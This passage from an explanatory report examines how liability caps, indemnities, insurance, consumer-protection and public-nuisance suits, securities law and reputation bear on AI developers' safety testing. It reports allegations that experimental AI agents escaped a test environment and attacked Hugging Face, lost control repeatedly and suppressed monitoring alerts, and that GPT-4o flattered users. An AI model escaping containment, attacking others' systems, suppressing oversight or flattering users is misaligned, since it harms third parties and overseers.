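Someone who pays $20 a month could therefore recover at most $240 from OpenAI or $120 from Anthropic, and someone who uses the free version could recover at most $100. CryptoSlate's *X claims the right to share your private AI chats with everyone* reports that the 2026 terms of X, the social network that offers the chatbot Grok, cap the company's liability at $100 per dispute and bar most class actions.

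*The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, says that OpenAI's business terms cap the company's liability at 12 months' fees, as Anthropic's do. OpenAI, Microsoft and Google also indemnify business customers against intellectual property claims. But these indemnities don't cover wrongful death, bodily injury or AI-driven cyberattacks, which are the harms that safety testing is supposed to prevent.

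### How a cap and an indemnity move a loss

Suppose a clinic pays Anthropic $200,000 a year and builds an advice chatbot on its model. The chatbot gives a patient dangerous advice, and the patient sues and wins $10 million. The jury assigns 60% of the fault to Anthropic, for releasing the model without a test that would have revealed the danger, and 40% to the clinic, for not supervising the chatbot. Assume the patient can collect the whole sum from either company, which can then recover the other's share from it.

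| Situation | Developer bears | Clinic bears |
|---|---|---|
| The contract does not mention liability | $6 million | $4 million |
| The cap applies and the patient collects from the clinic | $0.2 million | $9.8 million |
| The cap applies and the patient collects from the developer | $9.8 million | $0.2 million |
| The clinic's indemnity applies and the patient collects from the developer | $0 | $10 million |

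In the second row, the cap reduces the clinic's claim against the developer from $6 million to a year's fees. The developer might owe even less, because the terms also exclude indirect losses. In the third row the roles are reversed, and the developer can't recover the clinic's share either, because Anthropic's cap limits what each side owes the other. Who bears the loss therefore depends largely on whom the patient sues, which is probably the clinic because that is the company the patient knows.

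The indemnity in the last row has no cap and applies if, for example, the clinic broke Anthropic's usage policy. Anthropic loses this protection to the extent that the claim arises from its own fraud, wilful misconduct, lawbreaking or breach of contract, but the list does not include negligence. The clinic could still contest the bill, because California courts usually require explicit wording before they make one company pay for another's active negligence.

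If the patient's $10 million claim had instead been a publisher's claim that the chatbot's answers infringed copyright, Anthropic would normally have had to pay all of it.

### Strangers, and clauses that courts reject

A contract binds only the parties that agreed to it. A liability cap in the developer's contract with a clinic can't reduce what the developer owes a patient, and an indemnity only determines which company reimburses the other afterwards. If the clinic is insolvent, the developer still has to pay the patient and may never get the money back.

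The developer's own users did agree to its terms, at least formally. American courts generally enforce limits on liability for ordinary negligence, particularly between businesses. But California law, which governs most of these contracts, has several exceptions:

- A company cannot contract out of liability for fraud or deliberate injury. In *New England Country Foods v. VanLaw Food Products* (2025), the California Supreme Court held that it cannot cap the damages for deliberate injury either.
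- The same court held in *City of Santa Barbara v. Superior Court* (2007) that a release generally does not cover gross negligence, an extreme lack of care.
- Courts may reject a release that people cannot realistically refuse. In *Tunkl v. Regents of the University of California* (1963), a hospital had made patients sign one before it would admit them.
- Minors can usually cancel contracts they have made. OpenAI accepts users as young as 13 if a parent agrees, so this exception could matter a great deal.

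Evidence about testing can therefore affect whether the liability cap applies. A developer that overlooked one useful test was probably just careless, and the cap may still apply. But a developer may have been grossly negligent if its staff warned of a deadly danger and it cancelled the test to meet a launch date.

The dispute over whether a chatbot is a product could also affect whether OpenAI's cap holds. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* recounts that courts threw out similar disclaimers for physical products in the last century, but those for software still stand. In *Vandermark v. Ford Motor Co.* (1964), for instance, a car dealer's contractual limits did not protect it from strict liability after a car's brakes failed. If courts decide that ChatGPT is a product, an injured user could make the same argument against OpenAI's cap.

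Arbitration clauses are harder to escape because federal law strongly favours enforcing them. Arbitrators are private judges whose hearings are usually closed, so evidence that a developer skipped a test may never become public. OpenAI's clause has not kept the coordinated ChatGPT suits out of court so far. Some claimants are parents or other relatives, and states differ on whether a dead user's agreement binds them.

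European law restricts such terms more tightly. The new product liability directive forbids manufacturers from using contracts to limit their liability to injured people, and older rules let courts strike out unfair consumer terms. Birhane (2026) examined the terms of six AI services from an EU consumer's perspective and raised concerns about how those terms handle responsibility and liability.

### What buyers can demand

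A buyer with enough bargaining power can negotiate better terms. It could ask for the full results behind a system card, the right to send in its own auditors, or notice before the developer changes the model. It could also ask for a warranty that a particular version met a stated standard. Such a warranty would need its own, higher liability cap, because otherwise the buyer could recover no more than a year's fees if the warranty were breached.

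In April 2025 the White House budget office told federal agencies to write AI contracts that let them test and monitor what they buy. A companion memorandum required agencies to test AI before using it for decisions that seriously affect people's rights or safety. That testing covers one agency's use of a system, so it would not show whether the underlying model could help a criminal attack a hospital.

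In a December 2025 memorandum, the same office told agencies buying language models to request at least an acceptable-use policy, a model, system or data card, guidance for users, and a way to report bad outputs. This is closer to asking for an attestation. But the memorandum carries out an executive order against ideological bias in AI, so it mainly concerns whether models are truthful and politically neutral. A developer could satisfy it without testing for dangerous capabilities.

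The European Union's model clauses for public buyers of AI, updated in March 2025, are more demanding for high-risk systems. A supplier that accepts them must manage risks, provide technical documentation and submit to audits. The clauses are optional for public bodies and suit finished systems, such as software for screening benefit claims, better than general-purpose models.

Private buyers have less bargaining power than their size suggests. CSIS reports that even very large companies accept terms from AI developers that they would refuse from other suppliers, because so few companies sell frontier models. Cloud hosts have more bargaining power, since many businesses get their models through them. But the largest hosts have invested in frontier developers or sell models of their own, so they have a reason not to be too strict with developers.

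Buyers also put their own risks first. A bank will ask whether a model leaks customer data, but it has little reason to pay for tests of whether the model can design a pathogen. If a developer does hand over a test report, it will probably do so in confidence, so only the buyer can check it, not future victims or the public.

### Is a safety commitment a promise?

Frontier developers publish safety frameworks and have made pledges to governments, and some of these read like promises. A statement normally becomes a contract only if it is definite and the other side gave something in return. A paying customer might argue that the developer's framework was part of what they bought.

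The terms of service make that argument difficult. OpenAI's consumer terms are the "entire agreement" with the user, apart from terms for specific services, and they replace any earlier or simultaneous agreement. Anthropic's terms have a similar clause. Both bind users to the developer's usage policy, but neither makes its safety framework part of the contract.

A customer could fall back on promissory estoppel, a rule that lets courts enforce a clear promise if someone reasonably relied on it and would otherwise suffer an injustice. For example, a hospital group would have a fair case if it chose a developer because the developer had promised to withhold any model that failed a particular test. But most frameworks leave the developer room to judge the results and revise the framework, so a court may find no clear promise to enforce.

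Business customers may have a better claim if the developer has promised them that it will obey the law. Anthropic's commercial terms, for example, require it to comply with the laws that apply to providing its services. If a developer with such a clause broke California's statute on safety frameworks, its customers could argue that it had also broken their contracts. They could end the contracts, although the contracts' liability cap would still limit their damages.

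People who have no contract with the developer have the weakest claim, because they can enforce someone else's contract only if the parties meant to benefit them. A voluntary pledge to a government is usually not a contract. A public commitment may still help an outsider's negligence claim, and the law on misleading statements may also apply if the commitment was false when the developer made it.

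### How insurance could reward testing

An insurer that would have to pay for a disaster has its own reason to ask whether the developer tested the model. In the earlier example, an untested model had a 0.5% chance of causing $10 billion of harm, and a $15 million test could reduce that to 0.2%. If the developer must pay for the harm even if it was careful, and insures the full amount, the premium before overheads and profit would be $50 million for the untested model and $20 million for the tested one. The developer would save $30 million in premiums by spending $15 million on the test.

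If the insurer can't tell a good test from a bad one, it has to charge every developer the same premium. A developer then saves nothing by testing, and it won't have to pay for a disaster its model causes, so it has less reason to test than it would without insurance. This loss of caution is called moral hazard. An attestation the insurer can check would help prevent it. The insurer could also refuse to cover an unattested model, or refuse to pay if the developer had lied about its tests. A false attestation would then have a serious consequence, which a false system card often does not.

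None of this works unless the developer would be liable. Comments in the Institute for Law & AI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models* (2025) criticise the draft for suggesting that insurance alone would make AI companies bear the costs they cause. An insurer cares about what its customer will have to pay, not about the total harm. In the negligence example where testing had only a 40% chance of averting the disaster, the developer owed nothing, so an insurer would have had no reason to reward the test.

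*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) makes the most detailed case for using insurance in this way. Trout, who works for a company that sells AI insurance, asks when insurers reduce harm by more than moral hazard increases it. Insurers have the most scope to do so when something other than moral hazard already makes companies careless. Frontier developers may be unable to pay for a catastrophe, are racing for market share, and have optimistic founders. They also share a reputation, so one company's disaster would hurt all of them, and the company that risked it would bear only part of the damage.

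Trout expects insurance to do little about small risks or defects that hurt a company's own customers, since customers can already punish the company by leaving. Insurance could do much more about catastrophes that injure outsiders. Insurers will not cover these risks by default, so Trout proposes a law requiring the major developers to insure against catastrophes. Ideally, the insurer would be a mutual, owned by its policyholders and specialising in this risk. Each developer would then help pay for the others' disasters, which would give it a reason to insist that the others test their models.

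A specialised insurer could inspect a few developers much more closely than an ordinary insurer inspects thousands of small businesses. But if the insurer were a mutual owned by those developers, they might settle on standards that all of them find comfortable. The same danger arises when courts judge developers by industry custom. The mutual could also pay out only what its members and reinsurers had provided, which might be far less than the cost of a catastrophe.

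### The lesson of cyber insurance

Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who study insurance law and cybersecurity policy, think insurers will do little to make AI safer. *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) describes how American officials hoped in the early 2010s that insurers would identify the best defences against hackers and give discounts to companies that used them. The cyber insurance market grew, but most insurers set premiums by a company's revenue and industry, not by how secure it was, so a company that spent more on security often paid the same premium.

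One reason was that insurers relied on questionnaires. A company could truthfully answer that it used multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity, such as a code sent to a phone) even if some old accounts lacked it. Proper inspections would have cost money and annoyed customers, who could go to a less demanding insurer.

Insurers also lacked data. Companies did not have to report most attacks, and attackers kept changing their methods. A wave of ransomware in 2019 and 2020 surprised insurers. *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) says that many policyholders' premiums doubled or tripled. Even insurers' claims records often did not show which defences had been in place, because the lawyers handling an incident sometimes didn't want that information written down.

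An insurer can reduce payouts by preventing accidents or by making its customer harder to sue. Schwarcz and Wolff worry that AI insurers will favour lawyers and symbolic safeguards over real precautions. An insurer might even discourage a developer from commissioning frank test reports, which could weaken attestation.

Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* gives a more favorable account of cyber insurance, crediting insurers with helping to make multi-factor authentication standard. The two accounts are compatible, since insurers may be able to spread a simple, well-understood precaution without being able to judge a company's security as a whole. AI safety has few such precautions so far. Schwarcz and Wolff accept that insurers could price some narrower AI risks, such as crashes by self-driving cars, which happen in public and often enough to provide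 data. For other AI risks, they want governments to require incident reports, audits and tests.

Their evidence is strong for ordinary businesses that use AI, which resemble the customers of cyber insurers. It is weaker for Trout's proposal, since developers could not switch to a more lenient insurer if there were only one. But even a specialised insurer would have little data on catastrophes and no settled list of effective safeguards.

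### What insurers have done so far

Most insurers have responded to AI by trying to exclude it. Since January 2026, they have been able to add a standard exclusion for generative AI to general liability policies. CSIS cites a report that by April, state regulators had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage from corporate policies. The insurer W.R. Berkley proposed to exclude any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. Some insurers have obtained permission but not yet used it, including AIG, which said it had no current plans to. By November, though, exclusions were spreading through general and professional liability policies, according to *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026).

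A blanket exclusion does not reward testing, because it applies to every model, however well tested. It might encourage testing indirectly if businesses that lose their cover demand warranties from developers, but they would be in the same weak bargaining position as other buyers.

A few specialist insurers are trying the opposite approach. Munich Re agrees a target error rate with the customer and pays if the AI system performs worse. Armilla covers inaccurate or underperforming AI for up to $25 million per customer, and Trout's employer, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, offers up to $50 million. Before insuring a company, underwriters at Beazley ask structured questions about how it governs its AI. These policies come closest to making attestation a condition of cover, but they are mostly for businesses that use AI, and their limits are far too small for a frontier developer.

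Frontier developers struggle to buy enough insurance at any price. CSIS cites press reports that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks, which is 3% of the $10 billion disaster in the earlier example. Anthropic warned in its IPO filing that even the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a severe incident, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). Anthropic also disclosed in the filing that insurance had not fully paid for its $1.5 billion copyright settlement, according to Sellers' *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (2026).

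AI risk is hard to insure partly because thousands of businesses rely on the same few models. Insurers normally count on their customers not all having accidents at once, but one flaw in a popular model could produce thousands of claims together. Insurers also lack the information to judge the risk. CSIS cites an analysis by the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re, which found that restricted access to the most powerful models leaves insurers to "price uncertainty rather than risk". Developers could give insurers better access, and an independent attestation might help even where developers can't.

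OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly considered insuring themselves through a captive, an insurance company that a business owns and funds. Microsoft, Meta and Google already use captives for some risks. A captive can set money aside for future claims, which helps victims. But the money at risk is still its owner's, so a captive adds no independent party with a reason to demand proof of testing. Trout would not let developers meet an insurance requirement with a captive alone.

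### Contract and insurance in the three test cases

In the user case, the terms of service could cap a claim for serious injuries at a few hundred dollars. Whether the cap holds may depend on the user's age, whether the chatbot is a product, and how reckless the developer was. A European user could largely ignore it. An insurer facing dozens of similar suits would have good reason to ask for tests of how the chatbot responds to people in distress. Such suits are becoming common enough to provide some of the data insurers usually lack.

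The patients in the misuse case have no contract with the developer, so the developer's liability cap doesn't affect them. The criminal may well have accepted terms that forbid hacking, but those terms give the developer little more than a right to close the account. The hospital's insurance may cover its losses, since CSIS reports that separate cyber policies still cover security breaches involving AI. The developer's insurer has a weaker reason to demand tests for hacking ability, because it is very uncertain whether the developer would be liable.

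Hugging Face had no contract with OpenAI when OpenAI's models broke into its systems during an internal test, so it had no contractual right to information or compensation. It asked OpenAI for a full log of what the models had done and for $100 million worth of computing power to build defences for the wider community. OpenAI had not agreed to either request when CSIS published its report. A developer's own insurance may also not cover such an incident. Some policies cover only the acts of a "user", and a policy that defines a user as an employee or contractor may not cover a model that acted on its own.

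## Misleading safety claims and public nuisance

California has sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face intrusion, although the state itself lost nothing. It relies on two legal theories that do not require an individual victim. Consumer-protection law forbids deceptive and unfair business practices, and public nuisance law lets governments act against conduct that harms the community as a whole. In principle, both can apply to a developer whose untested model has not yet hurt anyone.

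### Deceptive and unfair practices

Most American states have similar consumer-protection statutes. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) against OpenAI sets out the tests under Florida's statute. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably, to the consumer's detriment. The state does not have to find someone who relied on the claim. Like a false statement, an omission can be deceptive, usually because it makes something else the company said misleading.

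A practice can be unfair even if the company has said nothing false. Under one test that Florida cites, the practice must cause consumers substantial injury that they could not reasonably have avoided, and its benefits to consumers or competition must not outweigh that injury. Florida also forbids unconscionable practices, such as imposing very one-sided terms on people who have no real choice.

A developer that falsely says it has tested its model risks a deception claim, while one that skips the tests and says nothing risks, at most, an unfairness claim. Florida accuses OpenAI of deception for representing that ChatGPT goes through adequate safety testing, and of unfairness for offering ChatGPT without such testing. The unfairness claim is more ambitious because a court would have to weigh the injuries against ChatGPT's benefits, raising again much of the argument about reasonable care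 in negligence law.

State attorneys general bring most of the large cases. In California, district attorneys and some city attorneys can sue too, and so can private claimants who lost money or property because of the practice. Private claimants there can get an injunction and their money back, but not damages. Only public officials can seek civil penalties, which are capped at $2,500 per violation in California. Florida's maximum is usually $10,000 per wilful violation, and "wilful" includes cases where the company should have known that its conduct was unfair or deceptive.

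The size of a penalty depends heavily on what a court counts as one violation. If Florida proved that ten advertisements were deceptive and the court counted each advertisement once, OpenAI would owe at most $100,000. If the court counted each of a million Florida users as a violation, the maximum would be $10 billion. Judges can set a lower figure. In *People v. Johnson & Johnson* (2022), a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties for misleading marketing of surgical mesh, at $1,250 for each of roughly 240,000 communications.

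Courts also distinguish factual claims from puffery, the legal term for vague praise. Florida quotes OpenAI's statement that safety is "core to our mission", but a judge may decide that no reasonable consumer would treat this as a fact about ChatGPT. The company's claim that ChatGPT "helps keep teens safe by default" is easier to prove false. A safety attestation is even more specific because it names a model, a test and a standard.

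### Public nuisance

Governments have long used public nuisance law against problems such as blocked roads and polluted rivers. Florida defines a public nuisance as an annoyance to the community or harm to public health. California's Civil Code requires that a public nuisance be harmful to health or interfere with people's enjoyment of life or property, and that it affect a whole community or a considerable number of people at once. The interference must be substantial and unreasonable, and the defendant must have helped cause it.

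Public officials bring most public nuisance cases. A private person can usually sue only after suffering a special injury, different in kind from the public's. For example, a person can sue over a leg broken on an obstructed road, but not over having to take a detour.

The usual remedy for a public nuisance is abatement, a court order to remove the nuisance or pay for its removal. Abatement suits a continuing danger better than a past injury. A court could order a developer that offers its model as a service to add safeguards or switch the model off. A developer that has published the weights can't remove the danger, though a court might make it help pay for better defences elsewhere.

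American courts disagree about whether selling a dangerous product can be a public nuisance. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), a California appeals court upheld a ruling against three companies that had promoted lead paint for home interiors while knowing it was dangerous. The companies later settled for $305 million. But in 2021 the Oklahoma Supreme Court threw out a $465 million award against Johnson & Johnson over opioid painkillers, holding that public nuisance law does not cover making, marketing and selling lawful products. AI developers will cite the Oklahoma decision, and it will probably help them more in a case about a released chatbot than in one about an internal test, where the developer has sold nothing.

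### Florida's suit against OpenAI and Sam Altman

Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June 2026. The Associated Press's *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman* (2026) reports that the state's attorney general, James Uthmeier, called it the first such suit by a state. Four of the suit's ten counts are under the consumer-protection statute and one is for public nuisance. The others are for negligence, defective design, failure to warn and fraud.

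All the counts except fraud also name Altman. Florida alleges that he chose which features went into ChatGPT and pushed out the GPT-4o model without enough safety review. Courts do not hold executives liable merely because of their job title, so the state will need evidence that he took part in the wrongdoing or controlled it. If an executive had signed a false safety attestation, that evidence would be easy to find.

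OpenAI moved Florida's lawsuit to federal court, where it went to Judge Aileen Cannon, according to *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon* (Breckenridge, 2026). One of Florida's counts relies on breaches of a federal law on children's privacy, although the state insists that it is suing only under Florida law. *Judge Sends Florida's Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (Mealey's, 2026) reports that a federal judge returned the case to state court in September for lack of jurisdiction, without deciding whether OpenAI had deceived anyone.

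Later that month, Florida asked the state court to stop OpenAI from developing new models without third-party guardrails and from offering ChatGPT to minors, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*. Uthmeier argued that OpenAI cannot properly regulate its own technology, according to Walker and Lotz (2026), *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development*. Such an order would come close to requiring independent safety checks, but only for OpenAI.

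OpenAI answered that it had paused training its most capable models until it had further safeguards in place, and that it wanted rules for the whole industry, "not just one company". The motion was still pending in mid-November, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026).

### The October suits by other states

On 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI in their own courts. Bernard and Hendrix found that the eight suits share lawyers and long identical passages. The states mainly accuse OpenAI of keeping up a façade of safety. They point to its origins as a nonprofit, an unfulfilled pledge to devote more computing power to safety research, and age ratings that presented the app as suitable for children of 12 or 13. Iowa's suit has a separate count about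 testing autonomous agents.

The states want financial penalties and, Claims Journal reports, an order barring OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that those models are aligned with human values. The order would be difficult for a court to supervise because there is no agreed test for whether a model meets the condition. A judge would have to choose a test or appoint experts to do so.

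OpenAI replied that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving the model (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Texas also sued OpenAI and Altman in October. Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims* describes allegations that the chatbot often gives harmful advice and is addictive to children.

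### The nonprofits' suit against five companies

On 12 November, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to stop them from developing more advanced models. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* asks for no money. The other plaintiffs are Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI.

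Much of the plaintiffs' evidence comes from the defendants' warnings. They cite Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's estimate of a roughly 25% chance that AI's future will go "really, really badly", and a Google DeepMind paper on harms that could permanently destroy humanity. They argue that the companies don't understand their models well enough to control them and have no realistic plan to prevent further harm. Meta declined to comment on the suit, and the other companies did not immediately respond.

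The nonprofits accuse the companies of creating a public nuisance, but they sue under California's unfair competition law, which lets claimants sue over violations of other laws. They will have to show that they lost money or property. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), the California Supreme Court allowed a doctors' association to sue an insurer because the association had diverted staff time to counter the insurer's policy. The nonprofits may be able to make a similar argument about the resources they spend on AI risk.

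Even if the nonprofits can sue, they are asking for an extremely broad order. A court could accept that frontier AI is dangerous and still decide that elected legislatures, not a San Francisco judge, should choose whether to halt an industry. The nonprofits would have a better chance of winning a narrower order, such as one requiring secure test environments.

### California's suit over testing

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November for unfair competition and public nuisance. Unlike Florida's suit, his concerns how OpenAI tests its models, not the release of any product. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that hundreds of AI agents running on experimental models got out of OpenAI's research environment in July and attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days.

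California says the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It also alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs of trouble in the weeks before the attack. The deception claim concerns OpenAI's public descriptions of secure test environments and robust monitoring. California alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and continued testing when it had evidence that its safeguards were inadequate.

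These claims described a process, not the safety of a particular model. If California wins on this point, developers could be liable for the promises in their safety frameworks, even though the frameworks contain no test results and create no contract. OpenAI could respond that consumers choose a chatbot for what it does and ignore how the company runs its laboratory. But safety practices may matter to some of its business customers.

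For the nuisance claim, California needs to show a danger to the community, not just to Hugging Face. The state says that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and that any computer connected to the internet could be at risk. It also accuses the company of refusing to give investigators details of these incidents. That count does not show how serious most of the incidents were, so the missing details could help either side.

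Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices, pay civil penalties and give up any profits from the unlawful conduct. OpenAI says the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. A spokesperson told Boone that the company had strengthened its safeguards since the incident and published detailed technical and independent reports. Other companies' problems may explain why the incident was hard to prevent, but a false statement about OpenAI's safeguards would still be false.

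### The Federal Trade Commission

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a federal ban on unfair and deceptive practices, using tests much like Florida's. CBS News reported in October 2026 that the commission had confirmed subpoenaing Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer-protection violations. The commission reportedly wanted documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy. Later that month, Axios reported that the commission had also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. A subpoena does not mean that the commission has found a violation.

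The FTC has limited power to obtain money from companies. Since *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), it can't recover consumers' losses through its main route into federal court, and it usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive statement. It often accepts an order governing the company's future conduct instead. In 2011, Facebook agreed to independent privacy assessments every two years for 20 years. The commission later accused Facebook of breaking that order, and in 2019 the company agreed to pay $5 billion. A similar order against a frontier developer would in effect require outside attestation, with heavy penalties for ignoring it.

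### The duty not to mislead investors

Federal law already forbids fraud in the sale of a private company's shares. A developer that goes public must also file detailed statements with the securities regulator, and far more people can sue if those statements are misleading. Anthropic went public in November 2026, while Google's parent company and Meta have been public for many years.

Investors who buy shares in a public offering can sue if the registration statement, the document that describes the company to buyers, contained a false or misleading statement about something important. They don't have to prove the company was dishonest or careless. Suppose a developer sells 100 million shares at $80 each and says in its registration statement that outsiders tested every model before release. If the shares fall to $60 when buyers learn this was untrue, the company could owe them up to $2 billion.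 It would owe less if it could prove that something else caused part of the fall.

For later statements, such as a system card or a chief executive's interview, investors generally have to prove fraud. They must show that the company knew its claim was false or was reckless about whether it was true, and that the claim caused their loss. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court held that pure silence does not violate the main anti-fraud rule, though a half-truth can. A developer that publishes its favourable test results and withholds the unfavourable ones therefore faces a greater risk of liability than one that publishes nothing.

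Securities law also gives companies a reason to disclose risks, because investors can't easily complain about a danger the company disclosed. Anthropic's warning that insurers might be unable to cover a catastrophe may protect it from shareholder claims, but the Irreplaceable Education Fund quotes the warning as evidence that Anthropic's work is too dangerous to continue.

### When silence is safer than testing

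A developer that publishes a safety attestation takes on legal risks that a silent competitor avoids. States, the FTC and investors may have claims if the attestation is false, and claimants can use it as evidence if it is true but unflattering. Bonta's case against OpenAI relies partly on the company's own reports that internal agents had suppressed monitoring alerts and that more capable models are harder to supervise.

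Unpublished results also create legal risk, because plaintiffs may obtain them through discovery. Companies can keep some investigations confidential by having lawyers direct them, but that also keeps the results from users and outside researchers. The legal risk gives companies an incentive not to investigate, which Ramakrishnan finds especially worrying with frontier AI because society relies heavily on developers to discover what their models can do. Ramakrishnan concludes that liability alone is "not only inadequate but in certain respects perverse".

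An invented example shows how the incentive can work. A developer believes there is a 20% chance that its new model has a dangerous flaw. A $1 million test would reveal the flaw, and fixing it would cost another $25 million. If the flaw remains, it has a 20% chance of causing $200 million of harm. The victims would have a 30% chance of winning in court without test records, and a 90% chance if records showed that the developer knew about the flaw.

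If the test finds the flaw, releasing the model anyway would cost the developer $36 million in expected damages, so it will pay $25 million for the fix. Testing therefore costs an expected $6 million, which is $1 million for the test plus a 20% chance of paying $25 million for the fix. If the developer doesn't test, the chance of harm is 4% and its expected damages are only $2.4 million.

| Developer's choice | Developer's expected cost | Society's expected cost |
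|---|---|---|
| Test, and fix any flaw | $6 million | $6 million |
| Don't test | $2.4 million | $8 million |
| Don't test, when courts treat deliberate ignorance like knowledge | $7.2 million | $8 million |
| Don't test, when the law imposes a $5 million penalty for not testing | $7.4 million | $8 million |

Society would be $2 million better off if the developer tested, but the developer saves $3.6 million by not testing. The result depends on how much the missing records hurt the victims' case. If a jury would readily find the developer careless for not testing, as negligence law allows, the developer gains less by not testing, or nothing at all.

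There is some evidence that developers disclose problems despite the legal risk. OpenAI published reports about its agents' misconduct while states were investigating or suing it. But it disclosed the Hugging Face attack after Hugging Face had discovered it, when OpenAI could no longer realistically stay silent. Evidence about tests that companies decided not to run would be more revealing, but outsiders rarely learn about those decisions.

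### Making ignorance expensive

Courts can respond by treating deliberate ignorance as a fault. In *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, the US Supreme Court held that a company can count as knowing a fact if it believed the fact was very probably true and deliberately avoided confirming it. Failure-to-warn claims and Florida's penalties require less, since both cover what a company should have known. In the example, if victims had more than a 75% chance of winning without test records, the developer would choose to test.

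This works best for familiar dangers. Everyone in the industry knows that a chatbot may encourage self-harm, so a developer that avoids testing for it has little excuse. But a court can't easily blame a developer for not looking for a danger that nobody had thought of. Society most needs developers to investigate those unforeseen dangers, and Ramakrishnan doubts that any change to liability rules can fully solve the problem.

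Legislatures can instead penalise developers for failing to investigate, whether or not anyone is hurt. In the example, a penalty of more than $3.6 million would make testing cheaper if regulators were certain to catch the developer. If they caught only half of offenders, the penalty would have to exceed $7.2 million.

A law that penalizes developers also has to specify what they must do. If it requires a particular test, developers may run only that test, or run it badly. Ramakrishnan would give government institutions or neutral experts the power to ensure that developers investigate their models properly. An inspector with access to the model could ask for a new test when the old ones stopped being informative, which a court usually can't do until someone sues.

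### Deception and nuisance in the three test cases

In the user case, a state could sue if the developer had advertised its chatbot as safe for vulnerable people. It would not have to prove that the chatbot caused this user's injuries, which is the hardest part of the user's own claim. But the penalties would go to the state, and the user might get back only a subscription fee. If the developer had made no safety claims at all, the state would have to argue that the developer's omissions were misleading or its conduct was unfair. A nuisance claim would be harder to win, because a court may find that harm from many private conversations did not injure a right shared by the whole public.

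The hospital patients in the misuse case did not use the model or read the developer's claims about it, so a deception suit would help them little. Public nuisance fits better, since an attack on a hospital threatens public health, and the patients' injuries might differ enough from the harm to the general public to let them sue. They would have to show that the developer helped create the danger, and some courts would reject the claim because the criminal controlled the attack.

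California's suit against OpenAI will be the first real guide to how these claims apply when a developer's internal test damages another company's computers. The developer in that case has sold nothing, but it may have told customers and the public that its testing was secure. If it never said so, the state mostly loses its deception theory and is left with unfairness and nuisance. Damage to one company's computers may not be enough for nuisance, so the state would need evidence that the developer's way of testing endangered many others. The damaged company could try to sue for its own special injury. The state could ask for better containment before the next test, which would protect other companies but would not compensate the one already harmed.

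## Reputation and loss of business

California accuses OpenAI of misdescribing how securely it tests its models. OpenAI's customers can already read about the attack on Hugging Face and switch to another developer, whatever the court decides. A reputational sanction is a loss of business, staff, investment or goodwill that a company suffers because others think worse of it. People can impose one without proving an injury or a breach of duty, but they have punished AI developers much more readily for other things than for missing safety documents.

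### What a reputational sanction requires

People can punish a company only if they see what it did, know which company did it, care about it, and have another company to turn to. A missing attestation often goes unpunished because few people notice that it is missing. If a criminal downloads a model's weights and uses them in a crime, nobody may ever learn which model it was. Individual users can switch chatbots in minutes, but a business that has built its software around one model may need months, and only a few companies sell frontier models.

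If any of these conditions is weak, the whole penalty shrinks. Suppose a chatbot with 10 million subscribers, each paying $240 a year, is involved in a serious incident. If 60% of them hear about it, half of those blame the developer, a fifth of those care enough to think of leaving, and a quarter of those find an alternative they like, the developer loses 1.5% of its subscribers. That is 150,000 people and $36 million in annual revenue.

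Before release, the developer would multiply that loss by the chance of an incident. If the chance is 10% and a $15 million test would halve it, the test would save an expected $1.8 million a year in subscription revenue. The test would take more than eight years to pay for itself, and the model would be obsolete long before then. A developer with 100 million subscribers would recover the cost in ten months.

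### Customers, employees, investors and rivals

Developers depend on customers for revenue, but customers don't always want the safer product. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because users complained that the chatbot flattered them absurdly. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o that August, so many users protested that the company restored it for paying customers. Plaintiffs in some of the lawsuits over ChatGPT allege that GPT-4o was dangerously sycophantic.

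Business customers may demand more disclosure than other customers do. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scores developers on how much they disclose. The four companies that sell mainly to businesses earned, on average, about five times as many points as the others for disclosures about what goes into building their models. Four companies are too few to establish that customers caused the difference, and a company that keeps good records may also find it easier to sell to businesses.

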